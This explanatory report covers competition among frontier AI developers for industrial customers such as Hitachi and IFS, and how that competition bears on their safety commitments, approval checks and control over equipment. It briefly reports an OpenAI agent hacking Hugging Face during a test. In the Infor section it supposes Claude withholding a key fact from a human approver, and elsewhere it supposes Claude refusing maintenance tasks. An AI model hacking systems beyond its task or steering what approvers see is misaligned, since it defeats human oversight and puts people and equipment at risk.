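# Competition among frontier AI developers for industrial customers, and its effect on safety commitments

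## What do frontier developers sell to industry, and what have they promised about safety?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial-intelligence models that are among the most capable available at the time. The best known are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, build rival models. These developers want business from companies that make, move or supply physical things, such as manufacturers, railways, and electricity and water utilities. Industrial deployment means using a model anywhere in such a company's work, from doing its paperwork to running its plant.

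The same developers have published promises about how carefully they will build and release their models. Selling quickly can conflict with releasing carefully. OpenAI acknowledged this in late 2026, when it argued that shared safety rules would help keep competition for the market from pushing developers to take too much risk, as reported in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

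### Three routes into an industrial firm

Frontier developers mostly sell access to large language models, software that takes in text, images or data and produces text, computer code or commands to other programs. An AI agent is a language model that a company has set up to carry out a series of actions by itself.

The simplest way for an industrial firm to get a frontier model is to buy access from the developer. Staff use the developer's app, or the firm's programmers connect their own software to the model through an API, which lets one program call another. Developers also send forward deployed engineers to work inside the customer's organisation and build its AI systems. In May 2026, according to Forrester's *What Anthropic's Two Recent Announcements Mean For Manufacturers*, Anthropic announced a separate services company for this kind of work, to which Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and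 other investors committed roughly $1.5 billion. The company will start with businesses those investors already own, many of them industrial.

A firm can instead rent the model through a cloud company, often one whose computers it already uses. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service.

Industrial firms can also get a frontier developer's model inside software they buy from an industrial supplier. IFS, which sells software to companies with a lot of heavy equipment, has built a product called Resolve on Anthropic's Claude. According to *IFS Nexus Black builds industrial AI with Claude*, an Anthropic marketing piece about a customer, Resolve analyses thousands of equipment images and compares them with sensor readings to catch faults before something breaks. Engineers can use Resolve without dealing with Anthropic. At an IFS conference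 in November 2025, an Anthropic manager said that risk rises when AI enters factories, plants and field operations (Constellation Research, *Anthropic*, 2025).

Suppliers have industrial data that the developers lack, and they already have a place in the control room. Hannover Messe (2026), the industrial trade fair, reports a complaint from Roland Busch, head of the German engineering group Siemens, that many general-purpose models were trained on hardly any industrial data. In March 2026 the American supplier Honeywell began selling an AI assistant for control-room operators. In pilots with the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarms on average five to ten minutes ahead. Hannover Messe's account does not identify whose model makes the predictions. This is a general difficulty when developers sell through suppliers, because the brand on a product may not reveal who developed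 the model.

### One power station, two kinds of computing

A power station's office runs on information technology (IT), such as email, invoices, contracts and the staff rota. Its generator runs on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. If the email server fails, the staff lose a morning's work, but an OT failure can wreck the generator or hurt someone.

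Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to divide such a site into levels, from 0 at the machine to 5 at head office. At level 0, a sensor measures the temperature of a bearing, and an actuator opens or shuts a valve. At level 1, a small industrial computer reads the sensor and adjusts the valve. Operators at level 2 watch the equipment on screens and step in when something looks wrong. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network, where people order spare parts and plan budgets.

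In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and partners from five other countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. According to this guidance, predictive models trained on sensor data typically work at levels 0 to 3 of this ladder, and large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the company has exported from the plant.

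CISA and ASD's ACSC give a hypothetical example in which an operator wants AI to warn of generator failures 30 days in advance. The risk they list is that the operator replaces equipment too early, which costs money but injures nobody. A wrong decision about whether the generator is safe to run could injure someone. Language models can fabricate plausible falsehoods, and the agencies conclude that operators almost certainly should not use them for safety decisions in operational technology (OT). This is advice to plant owners, and a developer does not commit to it by selling to them.

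Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water and transport whose failure would endanger the public. NIST notes that OT exists in all critical infrastructures, but it is also used elsewhere, such as in biscuit factories. Some uses of AI in critical infrastructure don't involve OT, since a water utility may want a model only to draft letters. So when a power company adopts Claude or GPT, one can't tell much about the danger without knowing at which level the model works and whether it can act there or only advise.

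### Five kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a published promise by a developer about testing, safeguards, permitted uses, disclosure or the pace of development. Five kinds recur.

- Capability thresholds with safeguards: the developer names a dangerous ability in advance and says what protections it will add once a model has it. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, the company announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards.
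- Usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with a model. Under Anthropic's rules from 12 November 2026, operators of potentially dangerous autonomous equipment must be able to monitor and stop it, and it must stay safe if Claude disconnects, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*.
- Testing and disclosure: in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the company undertakes to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. This comes on top of system cards, the reports on capabilities, tests and safeguards that developers publish with a model.
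- Access limits, or trusted access, where only vetted customers get a capability. In November 2026 OpenAI let a few such customers use GPT-6 Cyber, which looks for security flaws in software and works out how to attack through them, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.
- Promises about pace. Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it would put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, as reported by Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

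These kinds of promise overlap in practice. A safety framework is a document in which a developer ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, and it usually includes promises about testing as well. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm, including biological and chemical capabilities. A framework can also include a promise about pace. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI.

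These frameworks deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons. A model that misreads a boiler gauge and ruins the boiler would cross none of their thresholds. The relevant promise for an ordinary industrial accident is the usage policy, and Anthropic assigns risks short of catastrophe to that policy and to other work. The cyber thresholds matter to industry indirectly, because an attacker could use a model that finds security flaws against a plant.

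### Who can change the promise

The law covers part of what developers have promised about safety. According to GovAI, the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The developers now keep their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices match SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers external reporting of serious safety incidents, the procedure for changing the document, and risks such as loss of control. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that, according to the company, go beyond current legal requirements.

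Anthropic also separates its voluntary commitments from its legal obligations. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the compliance document has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally, and the blogger thezvi repeats the charge in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The distinction matters for studying backsliding because the promises a company can withdraw without breaking the law are presumably those that go beyond the legal minimum.

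Contracts also impose binding obligations, but mostly on customers. Anthropic's consumer terms make users warrant that what they submit will not violate the usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to direct customers, those who come through cloud providers and resellers, and the end users of products with Claude inside. The company may warn, limit or cut off anyone it suspects of a breach. The law firm Marks & Clerk points out in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a business with a customer-facing chatbot may therefore have to answer for what its own users do. Anthropic writes the policy, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the current version on 8 October, about five weeks before it took effect.

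The developer can rewrite everything else on the list largely by itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It has revised the policy eight times since September 2023, including five times in 2026, though many of the changes were small. The safety officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and an outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but no customer or regulator votes on changes. Developers have even more freedom to change access limits and delays. OpenAI chooses who gets GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic may extend its postponement if it is not satisfied by January, according to HuffPost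 Greece's *Anthropic*.

### Did competition cause the change?

When a developer weakens or strengthens a safety promise, competition from rivals is an obvious possible cause. Three tests help to decide whether it was the cause, but each can give the wrong answer.

Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026 and was unusually open about why. It explains in the policy that if one company stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic is thus saying directly that rivals' conduct shaped the text. But a company chooses which reasons to publish, and blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that the old promise had become expensive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, and remarked that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every one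 of them, as thezvi reports. He has a point, because if no conceivable act would count as sincere, the stated reason can't be evidence of anything.

Timing is harder to misrepresent. If a promise changes soon after a rival's launch, the launch may have prompted it. But according to Mathur, Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart, so almost any change will fall shortly after some competitor's move. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new version echoed Anthropic's written "constitution" for Claude, and that it followed the disclosure that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The timing is consistent with both imitation of Anthropic and damage control after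 the disclosure.

In other cases, the timing suggests causes other than rivals. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewriting of the Preparedness Framework to that breach and to Astra approaching the critical cyber threshold. HuffPost Greece notes that Anthropic's winter delay was its first major announcement after its stock-market listing, so investors may have been another audience. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

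Relying on timing can also miss a real effect of competition. Anthropic wrote that it feared a careful developer would fall behind careless ones, and that it wanted to prepare for this although it had not yet happened. Someone who looked only for a rival's move just before the February rewrite might find none and wrongly conclude that competition played no part.

The last test is to compare developers. If one under less commercial pressure made the same change at about the same time, pressure probably wasn't the cause, and a new law or a shared scare is a better guess. This is in principle the strongest of the three tests, because it estimates what would have happened without the pressure. But it is hard to apply, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and none is free of pressure. Even Google, which has its advertising income to live on, competes for the same business customers.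 Developers also copy one another, so a company under little pressure may adopt a change that began with one under a great deal. Their models also differ in capability. A developer whose models have never come near a critical cyber threshold has had no reason to restrict access, so its unchanged rules don't show whether it would exercise restraint.

All three tests share another problem, because competition takes several forms. Anthropic's explanation refers to other developers that train and deploy powerful models, but doesn't mention factories or utilities. Even good evidence that rivals' progress influenced the policy would not show whether competition for industrial customers played a part.

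## How do rival developers win industrial customers?

The Japanese engineering group Hitachi works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. It makes trains, railway signalling and power grid equipment, and employs about 290,000 people. It also develops software for essential services, and in June 2026 it counted about 15,000 such systems running in Japan alone. An AI developer that wins Hitachi's business gets a very large office customer, and may also reach the railways and utilities that buy from Hitachi.

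The developers reach those railways and utilities through HMAX, a suite of AI products that Hitachi sells to infrastructure operators. It uses data from grids, railways and factory equipment. In one application that Hitachi (2026) describes, software analyses sound and vibration readings to find faults on a railway. In another, generative AI speeds up the algorithms that optimise energy use on a power grid. All four developers now have some part in HMAX, but they have agreed to do quite different things.

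### Four developers in one customer

OpenAI contacted Hitachi in late September 2025. A week later its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Hitachi's Tokyo office, heard a 15-minute presentation, asked a series of questions and signed a memorandum of understanding on the spot, according to *Why OpenAI and Nvidia Chose Hitachi* (Kurasawa, 2026). A Hitachi executive who was there called the speed almost unimaginable for a traditional Japanese company. The memorandum did not deploy any model on equipment, so the speed is less alarming than it sounds.

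Most of the memorandum concerned things that OpenAI needed, so at this stage OpenAI was at least as much a possible customer of Hitachi as a supplier to it. According to Hitachi's October 2025 release, the companies agreed to plan together how to limit the load of OpenAI's data centres on the electricity network, secure equipment with long delivery times, and build faster from prefabricated parts. They would also "explore" whether Hitachi could supply cooling and storage. OpenAI's language models came last on the list, and Hitachi promised only to explore integrating them more deeply into its digital products, including HMAX.

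Later accounts make the memorandum sound more like a software sale. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal* describes it as focused on applying OpenAI's technology to Lumada, Hitachi's digital business, which includes HMAX, but that was the least definite of the memorandum's three items.

Anthropic's partnership with Hitachi, announced on 19 May 2026, went further. In its release, Hitachi committed to deploying "advanced AI, including Anthropic's Claude models" across all its business processes for about 290,000 employees, and said it aims to become one of the world's largest corporate users of Claude. This is a looser commitment than the headline version, in which every employee gets Claude. An employee who uses only Google's Gemini would count towards the 290,000, and one Hitachi division was already introducing Gemini.

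Other parts of the agreement are firmer. Hitachi says it will integrate Claude's reasoning into HMAX so that staff can manage equipment by asking questions in ordinary language and plan maintenance at lower cost. The companies will also train about 100,000 Hitachi employees as what they call AI professionals. According to Avasant's *Hitachi Partners with Anthropic to Build a Foundation for Physical AI*, the programme starts with a target of 10,000 active users and includes workshops and certification. Hitachi also set up the Frontier AI Deployment Center, with staff in North America, Europe and Asia. Its first project was a joint team of about 100 experts from the two companies, which Hitachi expects to grow to 300.

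On 17 June, four weeks later, Hitachi announced an expansion of its work with OpenAI. Engineers from both companies would use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to read the source code of old computer systems whose original engineers have retired. Codex would help them work out what a system was designed to do, and the work would continue through the testing of its replacement. Hitachi intends to sell the resulting service to financial institutions first, then to other industries. The cyber-security part was more tentative, since Hitachi "plans" to get access to OpenAI's security models and "will explore" using them for defence.

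In the June release, Hitachi says it will apply what it learns from its work with OpenAI on old banking software to HMAX, a product suite whose uses include running railways. The hub for this will be the Frontier AI Deployment Center, which Hitachi launched with a team from Anthropic. Claude is also going into HMAX.

Google's deal, announced on 9 June, also involves the centre. In its June 2026 release on Google Cloud, Hitachi says it will build Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for AI agents, into HMAX. It had already tried the platform on maintenance and inspection work at Hitachi Power Solutions, a subsidiary that serves power and industrial customers, and reported that the trial confirmed a potential to improve quality and efficiency. One intended use is comparing images of equipment to spot changes. Jun Abe, a Hitachi executive, praised Anthropic's "highly trusted AI technology" in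 May, and three weeks later he praised Google for "the world's most advanced AI implementation approaches".

Nvidia, best known for the chips on which other developers train their models, is an older partner. Kurasawa reports that Hitachi built the first version of HMAX on Nvidia's technology. Nvidia also publishes open models, which customers can download and run on their own machines. Under an agreement that Hitachi announced in July 2026, the two companies are building a platform on which a supervising AI agent assigns tasks to other agents and to equipment from different manufacturers. The platform is still in technical validation. The equipment Hitachi lists for the trials includes control valves and four-legged robots, so this agreement comes closer than the others to having AI operate machinery.

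Nvidia's open models have a commercial advantage in this market because some industrial customers don't want their systems connected to anything outside. Ryo Harada, a Goldman Sachs analyst, told Kurasawa that Hitachi's digital business had grown more slowly in energy than in rail, partly because energy customers were reluctant to connect their systems to networks for security reasons. Customers can run an open model inside the plant, without the outside connection that an internet-only model requires.

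The four developers do partly different jobs for Hitachi, but some of those jobs overlap. Codex reads old code, Gemini handles camera images, and Nvidia's models run on site. Hitachi also wants Claude to write and analyse code in customers' systems, which is close to what it wants from Codex, and it wants both Claude and Gemini for maintenance. In its September 2026 release launching a security service called HMAX Cyber, Hitachi credited what it had learned about frontier AI from working with "companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google Cloud". None of these releases mentions an exclusive arrangement. Each developer probably has some of Hitachi's work already and competes with the others, task by task, for a larger share.

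The timing is weaker evidence that the developers were racing each other. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all announced deals with Hitachi within a month, but Google's alliance with Hitachi dates from May 2024 and OpenAI's memorandum was eight months old, so both had reason to expand without prompting from Anthropic. Hitachi may equally have set the timetable itself, since it was building its own teams of forward deployed engineers that spring and drew on several developers to do it.

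### Selling through the supplier

A developer can reach factories and utilities through a company they already buy from, as with HMAX. Another example is Resolve, an IFS product built on Claude and launched on 13 November 2025 (IFS, 2025). Its best-documented customer is the Scottish distiller William Grant & Sons.

Before Resolve, the distillery's information was scattered and 38% of its repairs were emergencies. Resolve reads the plant's engineering drawings and connects to sensors already installed. When something goes wrong, a technician can record a rattling pipe or film a part moving oddly, and Resolve suggests what the fault is. In the cases IFS describes at the distillery, a person then does the repair.

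IFS reports that the distillery expects to save £8.4 million a year, but this is the site team's own estimate of the savings once the new way of working is routine. IFS also claims that gas and electricity companies can restore power 40% faster after a disaster than they could "without a comparable tool". It doesn't name a utility that has done so, and the comparison seems to measure the benefit of having any such tool rather than this one. Anthropic also claims 25% faster fault resolution, but doesn't explain how it was measured. At the time of the launch, ERP Today's *IFS Deepens Industrial AI Push with Anthropic Partnership* described several of the joint products as in customer pilots.

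Anthropic can reach many industrial users through one sale to IFS, which has sold software to heavy industry for four decades. Garvan Doyle of Anthropic told ERP Today that his company chose IFS for its credibility in the field and its experience of complex industrial settings. A customer such as a distillery doesn't have to compare Claude with GPT or Gemini, because IFS has already done so on its behalf.

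It also leaves Anthropic dependent on IFS. If IFS found a better or cheaper model, it could in principle put that model inside Resolve, and the technicians using it might not notice. How hard this would be depends on how IFS built the product. Part of Resolve uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard Anthropic created for connecting models to other software, so those connections should keep working with a different model. Other parts use Anthropic's own kit for building agents, and IFS would presumably have to rebuild more of those.

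Anthropic has since started selling this way in cyber-security too. In October 2026 Hitachi became a founding partner in Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. According to Hitachi (2026), the program puts Claude into the products of firms that build and protect systems for infrastructure operators.

### Placing engineers with the customer

Many industrial firms don't have a supplier like IFS to do the work, and their own staff may not know how to connect a language model to a thirty-year-old stock system. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a company to solve this problem, one week apart.

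Anthropic's venture with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and others came first, on 4 May, and will serve mid-sized companies. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), Anthropic engineers will work with the new firm's staff to find where Claude would help most and build systems around it. AltsWire lists manufacturing among the target industries, along with healthcare, retail and others. Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs told AltsWire that engineers of this kind had typically been reserved for the largest enterprises. Forrester expects manufacturers to end up with Claude in their operational systems and in the software that runs purchasing, product design and the supply chain.

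The OpenAI Deployment Company (2026) followed on 11 May with over $4 billion, against about $1.5 billion for Anthropic's venture. Its ownership also differs, with OpenAI holding a majority stake and control. OpenAI also agreed to buy a consulting firm, Tomoro, which would add about 150 engineers and deployment specialists once regulators approve. Tomoro's named clients are a supermarket chain (Tesco), an airline (Virgin Atlantic) and a maker of mobile games (Supercell), so there is little sign in that list that the firm has experience in factories or power stations.

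A typical project starts with a short study of where AI could create the most value. OpenAI's engineers and the customer's managers then choose a few processes, and the engineers build systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's "data, tools, controls, and business processes". OpenAI advertises that its engineers, unlike ordinary consultants, know where the models are heading and can design for abilities that don't exist yet. This also gives customers a reason to hesitate, because a system designed around one developer's next model will probably be awkward to move to another's.

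According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's venture puts it in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms, while OpenAI brought in consultants as investors, including McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini. Both companies chose investment firms as partners because these firms can introduce a supplier to the companies they own. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

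Goldman Sachs is a founder of Anthropic's venture and a founding partner in OpenAI's, so it benefits whichever developer wins more customers. Its double role also makes it harder to read OpenAI's launch as a reply to Anthropic's. OpenAI could hardly have assembled its 19 partners in the seven days between the announcements. Both developers had probably seen for some time that customers were struggling to put models to use, and each may have known roughly what the other was planning.

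### Selling the platform

A developer can also sell software that customers use to build and supervise their AI agents, as OpenAI does with Frontier. OpenAI says an energy producer uses Frontier but doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't ask it what the agents did or whether they had anything to do with its equipment.

Google's platform, Gemini Enterprise, is easier to follow because Hitachi has named the subsidiary where it tried the platform. Gemini Enterprise takes in camera footage and large amounts of sensor data, and agents built on it can then carry out a series of tasks. Once a firm has set up agents on such a platform, given them permissions and connected them to its databases, it has a reason to stay even if another developer's model overtakes Gemini. In this respect, selling a platform is worth more to the developer than selling a model alone.

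Hitachi seems to have seen this too, and is building its own platforms. The one it is developing with Nvidia is meant to coordinate agents and machines from any manufacturer. Hitachi also says its engineers will design systems that combine a closed environment for the customer's secrets with "the frontier AI of partner companies". In November 2026 Hitachi Digital (2026) launched HARC Compose, which manages software that AI agents write and works with products from several vendors. If customers adopt these platforms, Hitachi will decide which model gets which task, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will compete to be chosen.

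Microsoft is harder to classify because it sells both cloud computing and its own AI products. Hitachi Energy (2026) names Microsoft among the partners that helped set up an architecture connecting its own data, digital systems and AI, which it uses, for example, to foresee shortages of parts. This is only weak evidence about whether Microsoft won the work with a model or with the cloud services that Hitachi Energy needed anyway.

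### Keeping the model replaceable

Like Hitachi, its German competitor Siemens avoids depending on one developer by buying models from several. Siemens's Roland Busch has complained that general-purpose models lack industrial data, and this lack explains much of the bargaining position of companies like his. Several sellers now offer capable language models, but decades of records about how turbines fail are not so widely available, and the companies that own them would be unwise to tie them to a single model.

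In September 2026, Hitachi added a product called HMAX Data Fabric. According to Hitachi (2026), it collects field data and the unwritten knowledge of experienced workers, and stores both as a map of connected facts that AI can use. If a veteran engineer's knowledge of a substation is in Hitachi's database, Hitachi can give it to Claude this year and to Gemini the next. If that knowledge were in instructions and tools that only one developer's model could use, Hitachi would have to collect much of it again to change models.

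None of the Hitachi releases gives a price for the models, so any effect on what developers charge has to be inferred. A buyer with several models already installed can send each task to the cheapest one that does it adequately. If one developer raises its prices, the buyer can move some of the work to another without cancelling a contract. That should hold down prices for tasks that several models do well, such as summarising a maintenance log, but have less effect where one model is clearly better.

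Switching models still takes work, and more in industry than in an office, because somebody has to check that the new model reads the drawings correctly and doesn't invent a fault. Doyle told ERP Today that good industrial AI depends on evaluations, in which people who know the equipment define what the system may safely do. This safety practice also makes switching easier, because a company that owns a thorough set of such tests can run them on a rival's model and learn fairly soon whether it can change. Without them, it has to stay with its current model or take a chance on a new one.

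Developers have several ways to keep customers. Anthropic is helping to design the training for Hitachi's 100,000 AI professionals, and people tend to keep using the tools they learned on. A developer's engineers become hard to replace after working at a customer's company for months. OpenAI promises that its systems will improve as new models arrive, which attracts customers and gives them a reason to wait for OpenAI's next model rather than try a competitor's.

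This competition affects safety in a way that would be difficult to see from outside. If Claude refused certain maintenance tasks as too risky, or Anthropic took longer to approve a new use, Hitachi could give that work to another model in the same suite, and no one would announce a lost contract. The developer would see only that its model was getting less of the work. A developer could also lose work this way if its model misread gauges. Whether developers lose work more often for caution or for carelessness depends on what customers check before they assign it.

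### What the announcements disclose about safety

Sellers of these products emphasize safety. Kriti Sharma, who runs the IFS division behind Resolve, called Anthropic's commitment to safe AI "non-negotiable" in industries where lives can be at stake. Hitachi wrote in May that infrastructure needs exceptional safety and reliability and that Claude meets these requirements. These statements are evidence that a reputation for safety helps win industrial customers, or at least that sellers think it does. But neither company cites a test that Claude passed, or specifies what Claude may not do in a plant or who must approve its advice.

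The table below counts something as a safety term only if it names a safeguard, limits use, or requires a person to supervise. By this measure, OpenAI's expansion and Nvidia's platform are the two most informative agreements. Hitachi says it will explore OpenAI's security models with "appropriate safeguards, governance, and human oversight", but it doesn't define "appropriate" and attaches no such condition to the Codex work. For Nvidia's platform, it describes a method. Before the system issues an instruction, a simulation is supposed to account for the site's physical limits and safety rules in order to suppress the AI's hallucinations. The agents also run in an isolated software environment that restricts what they can reach. Hitachi still has to validate both measures, and it has published no standard that the system must meet.

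In the table, "none" means only that the public announcement contains no such terms. They may still exist in the contracts, which the companies haven't published, and Anthropic's usage policy applies whether or not a press release mentions it. The announcement of the OpenAI Deployment Company's launch also contains no such terms, but the table leaves it out because that agreement was with investors, not an industrial customer.

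| Date | Agreement | Sector | Stated use | Safety terms disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 (signed 2 October) | Hitachi and OpenAI, memorandum | Data centres and their power supply | Joint plans for power, equipment and construction; language models in HMAX only to be explored | None |
| 13 November 2025 | IFS and Anthropic | Manufacturing, energy, utilities, aerospace and others | Claude inside Resolve, to predict failures and diagnose faults | None; general claims about safe AI |
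| 19 May 2026 | Hitachi and Anthropic | Energy, transport, manufacturing, finance | AI "including" Claude for about 290,000 staff; Claude in HMAX | None; general claims about safety and trust |
| 9 June 2026 | Hitachi and Google Cloud | Manufacturing and infrastructure | Gemini Enterprise in HMAX, including inspection by image comparison | None on how the models may be used; Google security products to protect systems |
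| 17 June 2026 | Hitachi and OpenAI, expansion | Finance first, then other industries | Codex to help replace old software; security models to be explored; lessons to feed HMAX | Safeguards and human oversight for the security models, without details; none for Codex |
| 16 July 2026 | Hitachi and Nvidia | Manufacturing and infrastructure | Platform to coordinate agents and equipment, in technical validation | Simulation of physical limits and safety rules; sealed-off environment for agents; no pass mark |
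| October 2026 | Hitachi and Anthropic, defence programme | Power, water, manufacturing, transport | Claude in security products for infrastructure operators | None in Hitachi's announcement |

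## How much control do these products have over physical equipment?

Many of the deals described so far put a model near a factory or a power grid, but the model may have no control over the equipment. How much control it has depends on what it can do before a person steps in. To illustrate the four levels of involvement, suppose that a bearing in a waterworks pump is running hot.

At the lowest level of control, the model only retrieves records, such as a pump's service history, when an engineer asks for them. At the second level, it recommends actions, such as slowing the pump because a bearing is probably failing. At the third level, it prepares the command to slow the pump and sends it once the engineer approves. At the highest level, it slows the pump without human approval.

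These levels are separate from the Purdue levels, which describe where in a plant a computer works. They also don't determine how dangerous a product is, which depends on what the model's action changes. A model that only recommends when to open a relief valve could contribute to an explosion, while one that reorders printer paper by itself is unlikely to hurt anybody.

### Claude for Manufacturing

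Anthropic launched Claude for Manufacturing, a plugin for its Claude assistant, on 12 November 2026. Anthropic describes it on its website as 17 skills and four connectors that help manufacturers draft quotes, quality reports and requests to suppliers.

A skill is a set of instructions for a specific task. *Anthropic launches 'Claude for Manufacturing'* (Kinney, 2026) lists tasks including pricing a new job, investigating a failed inspection, diagnosing a breakdown and finding another supplier. A connector links Claude to other software so it can work from the records there. The four connectors go to Autodesk Fusion (product design), Microsoft 365 (documents and email), and Infor and Oracle NetSuite, which manufacturers use to track orders, stock and money. All four are office or design software, and none is a plant's control system.

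For example, if a batch of shafts fails inspection for being too wide, Claude could compare the measurements with the design, look up who supplied the steel and draft a report. An engineer would then correct the report and send it.

In *Anthropic Debuts Claude for Manufacturing*, Thomas reports that the company says the person responsible can review and approve work before it reaches a customer or supplier. As described, this review is optional, so a factory could presumably let its staff approve work without checking it. The assurance also covers only work that leaves the factory, whereas the diagnosis of a breakdown goes to a technician in the same building. The technician will read the diagnosis before starting a repair, but someone who had to ask what was wrong may not be able to tell whether the answer is right.

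Frontier's *Infor and Anthropic Move Claude Into Governed ERP Transactions* (2026) reports that Anthropic presents the plugin as a tool for drafting and analysis that does not operate production equipment. (Frontier is a research site, unrelated to OpenAI's platform of that name.) Lauren Collett, who leads Anthropic's sales to businesses, told Business Insider much the same. So the plugin mostly makes recommendations, and some of its skills, such as reporting on production, do little more than read data. Thomas describes it as running tasks "on the shop floor", which makes it sound closer to the machinery than it is.

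### Infor's plugin changes the records

Infor sells enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which manufacturers use to record what they have ordered, what they have in stock and what they are due to make. Infor (2026) announced a separate product, Infor Industry AI for Claude, on the day Anthropic launched its plugin, and promised in the headline to turn "insights into actions".

With this product, a production planner can ask Claude about the records and then have it change them. Frontier gives as examples creating a purchase order, moving stock from one job to another, and responding to a production order that is at risk. Infor says that relevant changes remain subject to review or approval. That puts the product at the third level of involvement, but it acts on business records, not machines.

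Infor says the connection uses its existing logins, permissions and transaction logs. If this works as described, a planner who isn't allowed to make a £50,000 purchase can't make one through Claude either. Frontier points out that nobody independent has validated the vendor's descriptions. Volume may also be a problem, because companies set permissions for people who make a few dozen changes a day, and an assistant could prepare hundreds.

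Frontier makes the general point that approval is a weaker check than it looks if the model also chooses what the approver sees. To illustrate, suppose Claude proposes taking 40 motors from one order to fill another that is late and urgent. If Claude doesn't mention that the motors were meant for a hospital's ventilation system, the planner may approve a proposal she would otherwise have refused. Frontier therefore advises buyers to ask whether approvers can inspect the evidence behind a proposal.

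Infor also has to decide which changes need approval. A month before the launch, *Infor uses industry-specific AI to address agent hallucinations* (Faye, 2026) reported that Infor's own AI agents rely on human approval for "key decisions". A company in a hurry could shorten the list of key decisions. Each decision it removed would move from the third level to the fourth, and the company could do this without a new model and probably without announcing it.

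For now, Infor offers the product only to selected customers of one software suite. They need a separate Claude licence, and an administrator must switch the product on. Frontier found no independently verified figures on how many customers use it.

### The Model Hardware Standard lets agents run machines

Anthropic also has a project that does reach equipment. On 27 August 2026, it opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common method for connecting AI agents to physical devices. The preview is an early version for selected research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. Fortune (2026) called the project Anthropic's first foray into physical AI.

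Anthropic explains the standard as follows. Each device gets a driver, software that translates between the device and a computer. The driver offers simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. The owner then describes the device in ordinary language or answers an agent's questions about it. They might give the weight of a robot arm, which an agent needs to know to move the arm safely and can't always find in the code. The driver uses these descriptions to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits will be enforced. The limits might cover a robot arm's speed and angles, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*. An agent that has never used the device can read the file and start work.

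The limits therefore depend on how accurate and complete the description is. If the owner forgets to mention that the arm can hit a shelf when fully extended, the file may contain no limit to prevent it. Factories usually also have physical protection that would still work, such as a fence that cuts the power when someone opens the gate.

An agent can control a device one step at a time, or it can write a program that does the job without it. Anthropic watched Claude nudge a laser, check through a camera how far the beam had moved, and try again. Claude then used what it had learned to write a script that aligned the laser with a single command. The Italian firm noze observes in its *Model Hardware Standard* that in four published pilots, the agent's job was to produce such a script, which then ran without the agent. Engineers can test a fixed script before they rely on it, which is much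 harder with a model that chooses its actions anew each time. But a script repeats any mistake on every run, and it can't respond to something its author didn't foresee.

In another early project, at the University of Washington, an AI agent supervises a machine that copies DNA through cycles of heating and cooling, and halts the procedure at the right moment. The agent acts alone on physical equipment, which is the highest level of involvement, but the equipment is a laboratory instrument and the action described is stopping it.

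Most of the partners Anthropic names work in laboratories. Two makers of robot arms are the closest to ordinary factories. Doosan Robotics is testing the standard, including for automated quality checks, and Universal Robots plans to support it. None of the projects Anthropic describes is in a power station or on a railway.

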